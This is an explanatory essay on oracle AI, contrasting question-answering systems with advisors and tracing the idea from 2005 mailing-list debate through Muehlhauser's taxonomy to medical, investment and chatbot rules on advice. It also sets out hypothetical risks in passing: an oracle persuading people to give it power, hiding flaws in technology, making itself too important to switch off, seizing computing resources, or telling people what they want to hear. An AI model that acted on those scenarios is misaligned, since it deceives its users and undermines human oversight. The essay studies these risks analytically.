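# Question-answering AI and advisor AI: how they differ and how to keep their answers safe

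## Where the distinction comes from

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers. People ask it questions, and it answers in words or numbers. It has no robot arms, no bank account and no permission to run programs on other machines.

Researchers have discussed building very capable AI as a question-answering system, or oracle, since at least 2005. They hope that a system that only informs should do less harm than one that acts. An acting system with a mistaken goal can affect the world directly, but someone has to read an oracle's wrong answer, believe it and act on it before it does harm, and that person can refuse at any of those points.

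An oracle AI can be a question-answerer or an advisor. A question-answerer takes data and a question and returns an answer, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. An advisor takes data and answers the question "what ought we (or I) to do?", for example by recommending that we buy one drug and stop buying another. Luke Muehlhauser separated the two in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012) and claimed that neither offers an easy way to achieve safety. Earlier debate had mostly failed to distinguish them.

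### From a mailing list to a journal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place. By December 2005, people on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, already knew the oracle as Bostrom's idea. One of them, Michael Wilson, thought an oracle looked much easier to build than "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for AI that shares human values and acts on them. But Wilson warned that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it reshape the world as far as it can through the person who carries out the plan.

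Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that he had no settled opinion, but that an oracle's goal seemed easier to specify, which is still the main reason for favoring oracles. Yudkowsky's scheme required a machine to remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. An oracle's goal might be to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using these circuits and these sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. An engineer can check the time, circuits and page count. "Most accurate" is harder to check, but specifying it still looks easier than specifying humanity's extrapolated volition.

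Bostrom also listed things one might ask the oracle to do: find drugs to cure cancer, forecast what would happen if people did various things, or advise on how best to build more ambitious AI. Bostrom's short message thus included a design, a forecast and a recommendation without treating them differently. Wilson's warning clearly applies more to the recommendation than to the forecast.

The next dispute was over whether an answering machine could do without goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that it could not. Very few of the things a machine might compute and print are correct answers to a hard question. To find them, the machine has to select which facts to gather, which lines of thought to pursue and which output to give. A process that reliably makes such selections is already working towards a target, and more computing power would help it hit that target. In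 the extreme case, according to LessWrong's wiki entry, an oracle might turn all the matter around it into computing hardware to answer better. Yudkowsky thought people miss the goal because answering a question does not feel like pursuing one. When someone asks you the time, you say "7:30" without noticing that you wanted to answer.

In the comments, a reader named Shane objected by proposing a program that only uses incoming data to update one huge probability distribution, then halts so that people can inspect the result. He compared it to a very fancy version of GZIP, the file-compression program, and saw nothing in it that would try to acquire more resources. Yudkowsky answered that a program that searches through arbitrary other programs for good ways to predict might find one that contains a self-improving AI. Shane granted that this could be a problem but said he had a much less open-ended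 method in mind. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, and said that if it couldn't, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle. Both men had a point, since Shane could make his machine look harmless by limiting what it searched through, but Yudkowsky could then doubt that it was clever enough to be useful.

Yudkowsky wrote that he still reconsidered the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would add. Others found the idea more or less obvious. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in an exchange with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published. Karnofsky said that if you can design a computer to calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, you can design it to report the result instead of acting on it.

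Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom then gave the subject its first long academic treatment, *Thinking inside the box*, in 2012. They defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and reviewed methods of controlling one. They concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI that is free to act, but still not safe. A companion paper from the same group, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists some of the remaining risks. An oracle could talk people into giving it power, or hand them a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

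The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle is much easier to build than a safe acting AI. If libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each built an acting AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into its machine, so the machines would differ. If the same groups set out to build a safe oracle, they would all agree that it should stay where it is and answer questions accurately. The paper says the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to a safe oracle. An oracle could therefore be much simpler than an acting AI. The paper measures this, as a rough guide only, by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Specifying human values would take a very long program, which on this argument an oracle's builders can leave out.

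That argument is persuasive for questions about how strongly a drug binds, where libertarians and communists agree on what an accurate answer would be, but they no longer agree when the question is which laws a country should pass.

### The taxonomy of March 2012

Muehlhauser posted his taxonomy on LessWrong on 9 March 2012, working from an old draft by Daniel Dewey. At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The taxonomy has two levels.

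At the upper level, Muehlhauser divided oracles into those with goals and those without. A "True Oracle AI" is a goal-seeking system with a goal about answering, such as "answer all questions" or "have no other effect on the outside world". An "Oracular non-AI" has no goals and no goal-seeking parts. Informally, it is a "very smart calculator" that turns questions into answers. He called it a "non-AI" because he reserved the word "AI" for things that pursue goals. The scheme included both Yudkowsky's oracle and Shane's.

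Muehlhauser claimed that any oracle with goals acts through its answers to reach its goal, so it is safe only if that goal is fully compatible with human values. He thought a designer who started with the goal "answer questions" would have to add a virtually endless list of exceptions. For example, the system must not seize other people's computers to calculate with, trick the questioner into asking easy questions, or create a substitute questioner who asks only easy ones.

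At the lower level he divided the calculators without goals into three classes:

- An **advisor** takes a body of real-world data and computes an answer to the informal question "what ought we (or I) to do?" The user does not choose the question, which is always the same.
- A **question-answerer** takes a body of real-world data together with a question and computes the answer to that question.
- A **predictor** takes a body of data and returns probabilities for future data. Give it a century of temperature readings, and it returns a probability for each possible reading tomorrow.

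The differences are easier to see in the case of a river town deciding what to do about its levee, the bank that keeps floodwater out. A council member asks, "Should we raise the levee?"

The advisor, given the river records and the town's accounts, might answer "Yes, by a metre, before the winter". The predictor cannot take the question in that form. It might give a 4% probability that the river gauge will read above six metres next year, and the council would then have to work out how much that risk justifies spending. It might also give the probability that next month's minutes will record a vote to raise the levee, but that predicts the council's decision without advising on it.

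The question-answering AI is the harder of the two to define, because it does an advisor's job whenever someone asks it what to do. If the council asks how high the water would rise in a storm of a given size, the system returns a height. But if the council asks whether to spend money on the levee, a correct answer has to weigh the houses behind it against everything else the money could buy.

"Should we raise the levee?" is an ought-question, unlike "How high would the water rise?", because its correct answer depends on what is good or right as well as on the facts. Muehlhauser's objections to advisors and to question-answerers both depend on ought-questions, and he used the term "FAI-complete" to state the difficulty.

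FAI stands for Friendly AI. The suffix "-complete" comes from computer science, where a fast solution to an "NP-complete" problem would give fast solutions to a large class of other problems. Calling a task FAI-complete means claiming that it is at least as hard as building an AI that fully shares human values. Anyone who could do it could build a Friendly AI instead of an oracle. The label describes difficulty, not danger. If Muehlhauser was right, building an advisor would save no work compared with building a Friendly AI, though the finished advisor might be perfectly safe.

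He applied the label to oracles with goals and also to advisors, arguing that nobody can compute what people ought to do without a formal account of what they value. He also argued that a question-answerer either can answer questions about what people ought to do, which makes it an advisor, or cannot, in which case it will give many unsafe answers. Even predictors worried him, because a very powerful one might favour self-fulfilling predictions. He added that building a question-answerer without any goal-seeking techniques would itself be a considerable challenge.

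These claims come from a short, mostly informal post, and they are hard to reconcile with the Oxford group's argument from the same period. If every safe oracle requires a full account of human values, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi matters after all. Both sides could still be partly right, because an oracle that gives only facts might avoid the problem of human values while one that gives advice does not. But that would require being able to tell the two kinds apart, and the factual kind would have to keep giving only facts once people started using it.

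Researchers have since developed the predictor idea further. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that developers would explicitly train to have no agency, and describes it as a descendant of the oracle. It also concedes Muehlhauser's starting point that answers affect the world because users base decisions on them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the proposal by separating the part that predicts from the part that acts. Any searching or planning goes into explicit code that people can audit, and the predictor's output is meant not to depend on the effects it would have.

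The scheme Muehlhauser described in 2012 applies to today's language models, which nobody had in mind at the time, because these models answer questions and give advice in the same conversation. A user can therefore move from one class to the other between two messages without noticing. Studies of what people ask do not always separate the two kinds of request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, puts requests for information and requests for decision support into a single category, "Asking".

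Requests for advice make up a substantial share of conversations with AI, though estimates differ. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, based on a leaked OpenAI document, and about 6% of Claude conversations, based on Anthropic's own study of a million conversations. The OpenAI document is unpublished, so its figure deserves less trust. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that people increasingly treated models as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026.

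### Answering when asked and informing unasked

Muehlhauser's classes differ in what a system returns. They leave out who starts the conversation.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle, which answers questions, with two kinds of AI that act (summarised in Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 15*). A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. In May 2021 Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, pointed out that the oracle resembles a genie, since both wait for a request, but that the sovereign had no counterpart that deals only in information.

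Gooen proposed two kinds of system, the "informer" and the "controller". An informer selects information and sends it to people who have not asked for it, as a phone does when it suggests silencing calls during an important dinner. A controller is an extreme informer that makes suggestions on nearly every decision in a person's life, and its suggestions are so good that the person can expect to do worse by ignoring any of them. Gooen argued that a controller would control people if they trusted it enough, even though it has no formal power to decide anything.

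Turning an oracle into an informer takes very little engineering. Gooen describes a small program that asks the oracle every minute what is most important for its owner to know now, and whether it is worth an interruption. People hold back from running such a program mostly because they don't trust the system enough compared with themselves, and Gooen expected that trust to grow as systems became more capable.

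His distinction is independent of the one between question-answerers and advisors, since either can respond to a question or send information unasked. The council might ask for the river level or receive an alarm at three in the morning, and it might ask whether to evacuate or find an evacuation plan in its inbox. People who ask a question choose its subject and may know that it is an ought-question. They lose that protection when an informer sends them a message, because they choose neither the subject nor the moment.

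Commercial products now work this way. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", assistants in ChatGPT that "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot can also complete a purchase with the user's approval, so it is not an oracle. OpenAI restricts the work a dot does before any request, which it calls proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports, from the company's help pages, that during this research a dot can look things up in sources it has permission to use and keep notes for itself. The tools it has for the job don't let it directly message anyone else, edit anything through a plugin or operate a browser.

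In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. This is a fact about a price, but there is hardly any reason to send it to the user except to suggest asking for the $300 back.

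## What turns an answer into advice

Muehlhauser's one-line definitions do not explain how a plain fact, such as the new price of a television, can be advice. A more exact account has to start by defining a question.

### Picking a cell and picking an action

Many theories of meaning define a question by its possible answers. The philosopher Charles Hamblin wrote in 1973 that questions "set up a choice-situation between a set of propositions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning the claims that count as answers. In the 1980s Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed a stricter version, in which a question sorts possible worlds, or ways the world might be, into groups called cells. Two worlds belong in the same cell if the complete answer to the question is the same in both. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* places the two proposals in separate families,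 "answer-set theories" and "partition theories". Hamblin's answers can overlap and cells cannot, but on both accounts an answer selects among claims about the world.

In the partition version, a question divides the set W of possible worlds into cells C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ that do not overlap and together cover W. A complete answer picks one cell, and it is true if the real world lies in that cell. A partial answer only rules out some cells. "Which of drugs A and B lowers blood pressure more?" has three cells: A does, B does, or they tie. "How much does A lower it?" has a cell for every possible number. Someone who knew everything about the two drugs could find the right cell without knowing who asked or why.

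Advice picks an action, and for that the facts are not enough. The adviser needs a set of options, a forecast of what each option would lead to, and an ordering of those outcomes from better to worse. The ordering also has to be somebody's. Where outcomes are uncertain, the adviser has to know how much better one is than another, and the usual method is to give each outcome a score. The best option is then the one with the highest average score, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability:

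score of option a = Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

P(outcome | a) is the probability of an outcome if the person takes option a, and u is that person's score for it.

Suppose a woman's blood pressure is 142 (the upper number in a reading) and she wants it below 130. Drug A lowers everyone's pressure by 15 points but gives three people in ten a lasting cough, while drug B lowers it by 10 points and has no side effects. A would bring her to 127, and B to 132. Suppose she rates 127 without a cough at 100, and 132 without a cough at 80. If she hardly minds coughing, she might rate 127 with a cough at 60. Drug A's average score is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, which is higher than B's 80. But if she sings in a choir and rates 127 with a cough at 0, A's average score is only 70, and she should take B.

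The drugs and probabilities are the same in both cases, but the right advice differs. It can also change when somebody thinks of another option. If eating less salt would take off five more points, B with less salt gets her to 127 without a cough. That may be better than either drug alone for anyone who can tolerate bland food.

Once somebody supplies the options and scores, the ought-question becomes an ordinary question. "Which option has the higher average score for someone who gives a cough 0?" has three cells, like the question about which drug is stronger, and a good enough calculator could answer it. So a question-answerer can do an adviser's work if it is given the ordering with the question. "What should I take?" is harder because it doesn't include an ordering, so whoever answers has to find one.

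### Counsel, command and trust

Philosophers who write about advice mostly agree that the ordering should be the listener's. Habgood-Coote (2024) writes in *Thinking Together* that a speaker who appeals only to their own desires and goals is not advising. Advice normally starts from what the listener wants ("given that you're trying to get fit, take up running!"), although the adviser may also try to change what the listener wants. If an insurer told our patient to take B because B costs the insurer less, it would be using its own ordering, and she could fairly object that it had not advised her.

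Thomas Hobbes used a related idea to separate counsel from command. In *De Cive*, which Habgood-Coote quotes, he wrote that the reason to follow counsel comes from the thing advised, while the reason to obey a command comes from the will of the person who gives it. Habgood-Coote's example is a parent whose teenager is going to a party. "Be home by 10:30!" is an order. "Don't drink more than two beers!" is advice, at least if the household has no rule about drinking. If the teenager can show that a third beer would do no harm, the parent has to take the advice back, but the curfew stands however well the teenager argues. A command changes the scores by attaching a penalty to one of the options, while an adviser has to work with the existing scores, so advice can be mistaken even when the adviser has every fact right.

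John Searle, who classified the things people do with words, first thought that advising someone was close to stating a fact. In 1969 he wrote that advising is "more like telling you what is best for you" than like making a request. Ten years later he distinguished advising *that* something is so from advising someone *to* do something. A doctor might advise our patient that A often causes a cough, or advise her to take B.

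In 2005, Edward Hinchman described advice as an invitation to trust, in which the adviser asks the listener to treat the act of advising as itself a reason to act. For Hobbes, the reasons to follow counsel lie in the matter itself. A patient has Hobbes's kind of reason if she has read the trials of drug A and agrees with the recommendation, and Hinchman's if she takes the drug because a trusted system recommended it. When nobody can follow how a system reached its recommendation, trust in the system is the only reason users can have for following it.

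Habgood-Coote thinks advising is more than making statements or giving instructions, because people can also advise by asking questions. In his example, Fred is thinking of leaving his home town, but his partner is determined to stay. Fred's friend Alex asks him whether he has thought about how to handle a long-distance relationship, and what his partner thinks of the move. She doesn't recommend or assert anything. Habgood-Coote argues that she has still advised Fred, since they worked on his problem together and the decision remained his. Some people will find this implausible, and he admits that "Alex advised me, but she didn't give any advice" sounds odd. But a chatbot that asked our patient how she would feel about coughing through a concert could influence her choice as much as one that named a drug.

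### Wording, content and use

Someone who wants a machine to answer questions without giving advice must be able to tell answers from advice. There are three obvious ways to do this, but none works alone.

**Wording.** The simplest rule is that an answer becomes advice when it contains "should", "ought" or an instruction. This misses a great deal. "Watering your seedlings helps them to root" is perfectly good advice to a gardener. The linguist Miriam Locher studied 280 online advice columns and, by Habgood-Coote's account, classed only 31% of the advisory moves in them as instructions to do something, against 52% as statements. (Some of those statements may well have contained a "should".)

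The rule also applies to sentences that only report a recommendation. "The guideline says that people with your readings should take A" is a fact about a guideline, and anyone can turn an "ought" into an "is" by naming who holds the opinion. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of the predictor that Bengio's group is building, proposes the same rewriting for training data. Many web pages claiming that the Earth is flat become a set of true records about who claimed it. This should help a predictor tell facts from opinions, but a user can still follow a recommendation rewritten this way.

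Fornasiere and colleagues apparently saw that factual wording would not be enough. They think a safe public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask only in "fact mode", the form that the training data reserves for known information, and they could not ask how agents would behave. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would "factually" do in the user's position to make LSD. They are concerned there with misuse, but the example applies equally to advice, because a user can follow a prediction of what an expert would do in their position just as they would follow advice.

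A test based on content would count an answer as advice when it presents an act as the thing for the recipient to do, whatever the grammar. This test covers the expert chemist but misses the television alert, which mentions no act. It also misses "A lowers it more", said to a patient who has just said she will take whichever drug is stronger. Each possible answer to her question matches one of her options, so any answer settles what she will do. She could get the same result by asking for a prediction under each option and choosing the option whose prediction she liked best. Alex's questions to Fred don't present an act in this way either, so if Habgood-Coote is right about them, the test also misses advice given by asking questions.

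The remaining candidate is **use**, the idea that an answer becomes advice when the recipient is going to act on it. This explains the television alert, but it is too broad. A sailor acts on a tide table, and nobody thinks the printer advised him to sail. It is also too narrow, because advice that people ignore is still advice. One of Habgood-Coote's test sentences, about a restaurant, is "I advise you to go to Dotori, but you might not go", which makes sense. The biggest problem for a designer is that use depends on the reader. The same sentence would be advice to a patient and information to a pharmacy student, so nobody could tell which it was by inspecting the output.

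The account in terms of scores suggests a better test, which is to keep the facts the same, change what the asker wants, and see whether the best answer changes. Whether the patient sings changes "take B" but not "by 15 points." The test also works for the television alert if we apply it to the decision to send the message, since there would be little point in alerting someone who didn't care about $300. The test doesn't measure influence. "A lowers it more" passes as a plain answer even when the patient has already decided to act on it, because she supplied the ordering herself.

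### One patient and six questions

The table lists six things our patient might type, each with an answer a well-informed system could give. The last column shows what in the answer, if anything, comes from someone's preferences.

| Question | A possible answer | Ordering the answer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| How much does drug A lower blood pressure? | By 15 points | None |
| Which of A and B lowers it more? | A | None, since she named the measure |
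| What happens to me if I take A? | You would be at about 127, with a three in ten chance of a cough | A view of which effects are worth mentioning |
| How do I get below 130? | A would do it, and so would B with less salt | Her target, plus a view of which methods are acceptable |
| What would a good doctor prescribe? | A | The one the imagined doctor would use |
| What should I take? | B, because you sing | Hers, as far as the system knows it |

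Under the use criterion, advice may begin with the first question. If she has both prescriptions in front of her and is leaning towards the stronger one, the answer "by 15 points" could be enough for her to decide. If a student asks the same six questions to prepare for an exam, none of the answers is advice, not even the answer to "What should I take?"

Under the content criterion, advice begins with the answer to "How do I get below 130?", because that answer names things she could do to reach her stated goal. Under the wording criterion, it doesn't begin until the last question, the only one that contains "should".

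A sensible short answer to "What happens to me if I take A?" depends on what matters to her, even though the question looks like a request for facts and under all three criteria it would count as much the same kind of question as the earlier ones. Drug A would have thousands of effects on her, most of them too small or dull to report. A complete answer would be far too long, so any system that gives a short one has to choose which effects to include. The cough is worth mentioning in most conversations, and a slight change in how food tastes might be worth mentioning if she is a chef. Some of the ordering therefore affects the answer before anybody has asked for a recommendation.

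When she asks "How do I get below 130?", she supplies part of the ordering herself by preferring outcomes below 130 to the rest, but she doesn't say which outcome below 130 is best. A system that lists every reasonable way of getting there leaves that choice to her. If it names only drug A, it has made the choice by a standard she never gave.

"What would a good doctor prescribe?" is harder to classify. It has the form of a prediction, and in principle one could check the answer by asking some doctors. But one would first have to judge which doctors are good, and their prescriptions would already combine the medical facts with a view of how much a cough matters. If the imagined doctor knows that the patient sings, the answer may be the same as the answer to "What should I take?" If not, she gets advice meant for an average patient, and she couldn't tell that from the answer "A" alone.

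### How the law draws the line

Regulators have to decide what counts as advice, because firms need to know whether a product gives advice before they sell it. European investment law and American medical-device law each provide a working answer.

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as giving personal recommendations to a client. Under a regulation that supplements it, a personal recommendation must concern a particular financial instrument, such as a recommendation to buy, sell or hold a given share. The firm must also either present it as suitable for that person or base it on the person's circumstances. A recommendation made only to the general public does not count.

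This criterion depends on both an answer's content and its connection to a particular person. "Fund A charges lower fees than fund B" is information, while "given that you retire in three years, sell fund A" is advice, even without the word "should". A firm that presents a fund as suitable for a client gives advice even if it never looked at her circumstances, so it can't escape the rules by being careless. The directive covers recommendations whether the client requested them or the firm volunteered them, so an informer of the kind Gooen described would not be exempt because it spoke first.

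The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. Two concern the input data and exclude, for instance, software that analyses scans. The other two come close to the difference between answering and advising. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for them independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

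The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency reads these criteria. Software may give a professional information and a list of options, even in order of priority. It may not give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and its makers must not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgement. The exemption therefore covers a program that uses a patient's diagnosis of high blood pressure to show the doctor the current treatment guidelines. It also covers one that warns a doctor that a patient with asthma should not get a certain kind of beta-blocker (a class of heart drugs), even though the warning uses the word "should".

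If our patient's doctor asked what to prescribe, exempt software could print "1. B, 2. A" but usually not just "B". The ranked list reveals more of the ordering than a single name does, and a busy doctor can simply take the top line, so the difference may seem small. The FDA relies on the remaining criterion to make the list safer. In one of its examples, a ranked list of cancer drugs stays exempt because the software also shows the clinical studies, the reasons for the ranking and the relevant warnings. A ranked list of depression treatments loses the exemption because the software doesn't show the full studies or which of them best match the patient. In Hobbes's terms, the exempt program lets the doctor see the reasons in the thing advised, while the doctor has to trust the other program, which the FDA regulates.

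The same reasoning explains why urgent decisions fall outside the exemption. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which is called automation bias, and the FDA notes that this gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else. Urgency can also change how the FDA treats a forecast. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from a few routine measurements, but it keeps its oversight if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA can therefore regulate a system that returns only probabilities.

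Who receives the answer matters most. Software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, even when it would be exempt if a doctor used it. The FDA's example is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. Its other policies leave some patient software alone in practice, but our patient and her doctor could read the same ranked list and the law would treat the two cases differently. Regulators can apply this version of the use criterion in advance, because it depends on whom the maker intends the software for and how far they are meant to rely on it, not on what any particular reader then does.

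The line can also move. The FDA published an earlier interpretation of the same four criteria in 2022, and critics complained that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction later that month. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) highlights lighter enforcement for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. The FDA limits this to cases where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The exception is reasonable, since adding a bad drug to the list would help nobody. But the software or its maker then has to determine when the alternatives are bad enough to leave out, which also requires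 an ordering of the options.

### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

General chatbots answer questions about both drugs and investment funds, and their makers write their own rules. Moylan and Chestler (2025) report in *Next Steps For Orgs. Amid Updated OpenAI Usage Policies* that OpenAI revised its usage policies, effective 29 October 2025. The new policies barred people from using its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

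"Tailored" serves the same purpose here as "personal" in the European rule. The FDA also refers to licences, but only to define the health professionals who may receive recommendations from exempt software. OpenAI's rule uses licences to define the advice, so what it covers depends on which professions a state or country licenses. Advice on training for a marathon can be as personal as advice on blood pressure, but in most places anyone may give it without a licence.

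The rule does not require ChatGPT to stop at any of the six questions. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools will work as before and users can still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. The firm reads the change as an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes it as moving responsibility to users. How assistants respond to requests for advice is a separate matter from what the terms of use permit.

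By June 2026 OpenAI had narrowed the wording of its *Usage Policies* so that the ban applied to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others without involving a licensed professional. A patient who asks ChatGPT "What should I take?" for herself does not break that clause, but a company that sells her a blood-pressure app built on OpenAI's models would break it by answering the same question, unless it involved a doctor.

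## Whether giving advice requires knowing human values

Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that a machine advisor would need a formal theory of what people value, and he therefore called advisors FAI-complete. A human doing the same job, such as a doctor who supervises a blood-pressure app, has no such theory of her patients' values and isn't expected to have one.

### The argument of 2012

Muehlhauser argued that a program can't compute the answer to "what ought we (or I) to do?" until somebody has put the question into a form it can process. He claimed that this takes a complete formal statement of human values, or a formal method for finding them. He also claimed that answering the question takes a full theory of instrumental decision-making, which is how to choose the means to a given end.

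A Friendly AI needs the same two things. Someone who had both could build a Friendly AI by connecting the advisor to machinery that carried out its advice. Muehlhauser concluded that a safe advisor is at least as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

Both premises correspond to parts of the formula for the average score of an option a, Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome). The first premise is about the scores, u. Our patient needed scores for only a few outcomes and could supply them in a minute. The question "What ought we to do?" comes without a list of options, so u has to cover every possible outcome of every possible action. It also has to combine the scores of people who disagree. The second premise is about the rest of the formula: which options to consider, how to work out what each would cause, and whether choosing the highest average is always the right rule.

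The word "complete" makes the first premise very demanding, but with good reason, because a wider search is more likely to find plans that score well by sacrificing something the scores leave out. Suppose the river town's advisor scores plans only by their cost and by flood damage in the town. If the council is choosing between raising the levee and leaving it alone, the omissions hardly matter. If the advisor searches through every possible plan, it may find that the cheapest way to keep the town dry is to breach the opposite bank and flood the village across the river. That plan would score well because the scores don't include damage to the village.

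An early reader of the taxonomy gave a more extreme example: a cure for cancer that works by killing all cellular life. The reader admitted that nobody would fall for this, and that it was harder to think of an example that people would fall for.

### Testing the premises

The first premise allows "a formal method for finding" human values in place of a full statement of them. If asking the patient how much she minds coughing counts as such a method, the premise may be true, but it is easy to satisfy. Muehlhauser presumably meant something closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which would cover every subject. An advisor needs a method that broad only if it takes on any subject, and a good questionnaire could be enough for one that advises only on blood pressure.

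The second premise requires a complete theory of how to choose, which nobody has. Philosophers still disagree about some unusual cases, such as a tiny chance of an enormous gain, but most advice doesn't involve them. One unsolved problem does come up in everyday advice, because people don't always do what they set out to do.

Suppose our patient sings and rates drug B alone at 80. She rates B with a low-salt diet at 95 if she keeps to the diet, but at 70 if she gives it up after a month. The diet is then worth trying only if she has more than a 40% chance of keeping to it, since 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80. An adviser who recommends the best thing she could do will recommend the diet, but one who recommends the best thing she is likely to do may not. Philosophers disagree about which adviser is right, but doctors give useful advice anyway, so a full theory seems unnecessary for most purposes.

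Even if both premises hold for a perfect advisor, a good one could be much easier to build. The comparison with NP-complete problems supports this. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a large set of towns, but there is a fast method that always finds a route at most 50% longer, which is good enough for a delivery company.

Approximating values this way may not work, though. A route that is 10% too long uses about 10% more fuel, but an advisor whose scores cover 90% of what people care about could still recommend flooding the village, and the loss would be far more than 10%. So an advisor with approximate scores is much safer if it compares a few ordinary plans than if it searches through every possible plan. It also helps if someone who knows the village reads the plan before anyone carries it out.

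### Four objections

Another reader of the taxonomy suggested asking narrower questions. The user would list three options, state the goal, and ask which option achieves it best. As with the patient who supplied her own scores, the machine would then need no account of human values beyond that goal.

This works, but whoever states the criterion has to make the value judgment. Suppose the town can afford to protect only one of two streets. One has 40 houses worth $400,000 each, and the other has 100 houses worth $120,000 each. If the council asks which plan protects the most property, the answer is the first street, with $16 million of housing against $12 million. If it asks which plan protects the most households, the answer is the second. The machine only has to multiply and compare, because the council has already decided, perhaps without noticing, whether a rich household counts for more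 than a poor one.

For safety, that may be the right division of labour, since the voters elected the council to make such choices. It is less helpful if the council members consulted the machine because they didn't know how to weigh houses against households. Somebody also has to list the options, and a bad list can leave out the only good plan.

Doctors, lawyers and friends give good advice without a complete theory of value, which suggests that a machine could too. The usual reply is that human advisers start with most of the relevant values because they are human. A blood pressure of zero would meet our patient's target of below 130, but she doesn't have to tell her doctor that she wants to survive. Doctors also choose from a short list of approved treatments, so they rarely come across a strange plan that meets the stated target but does serious harm.

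One commenter on the taxonomy thought the objection still holds despite this reply. He could give his 12-year-old brother good advice without understanding him perfectly, and he didn't see why the advice would become harmful if he himself became much cleverer. He also imagined his father, whose goals for him differed somewhat from his own, becoming vastly more intelligent. He would rather hear his father's advice, and be wary of it, than give his father complete power over his life.

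The father example shows that advice from someone with slightly different values can be worth having even when it would be unwise to let that person decide. But in both examples the adviser is a relative who cares about the person he advises, and a machine's builders can't assume that it will care about the people it advises.

A person who receives advice can always reject it. A reader who couldn't see the danger in a question-answerer without goals wrote that it sounded like his daily life, where he uses tools to find answers and then decides for himself what is safe.

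Being able to refuse advice protects people only if they can judge it. In another exchange about oracles from the same period, someone imagined asking how to minimize future human deaths and being told to insert a certain sequence of letters into their DNA. Nobody could tell from reading the letters whether to do it. A cautious person would refuse, but would then have to refuse all advice of this kind, including advice that would have saved many lives.

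People could test such advice before using it, as they test new drugs. The reader with the tools also made this point. He thought a machine without goals was no more likely than a well-meaning but fallible human to design something that passed every test and still caused a disaster, though he granted that a machine trying to pass the tests would be more frightening. But testing takes time, and it works better for drugs than for advice such as whether to leave a husband.

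In 2012 most people in this debate assumed that somebody would have to write down a machine's values. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people care about from huge amounts of text. A model can point out that a singer would mind a cough more than most patients would, without having been given a rule about singers. The first premise looks weakest here, because a useful advisor seems to need neither a formal statement of human values nor a formal method for learning them.

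The reply is that a system can know what people value without being guided by it. A good swindler, for example, knows what his victims want and uses that knowledge to cheat them. A system that can predict what would be good for someone can usually also predict what that person would like to hear, and training determines which of these predictions shapes its answers. Data from the assistants people already use can help test both the objection and the reply.

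### How much of what people ask is advice

In 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published a large study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. The later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan has the same title and borrowed this one's categories. Automated classifiers sorted messages from 1.5 million conversations by what the user wanted. According to the summary in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "Asking", 40% were "Doing" (requests to produce something, such as an email or code) and 11% were "Expressing". OpenAI took this to show that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor.

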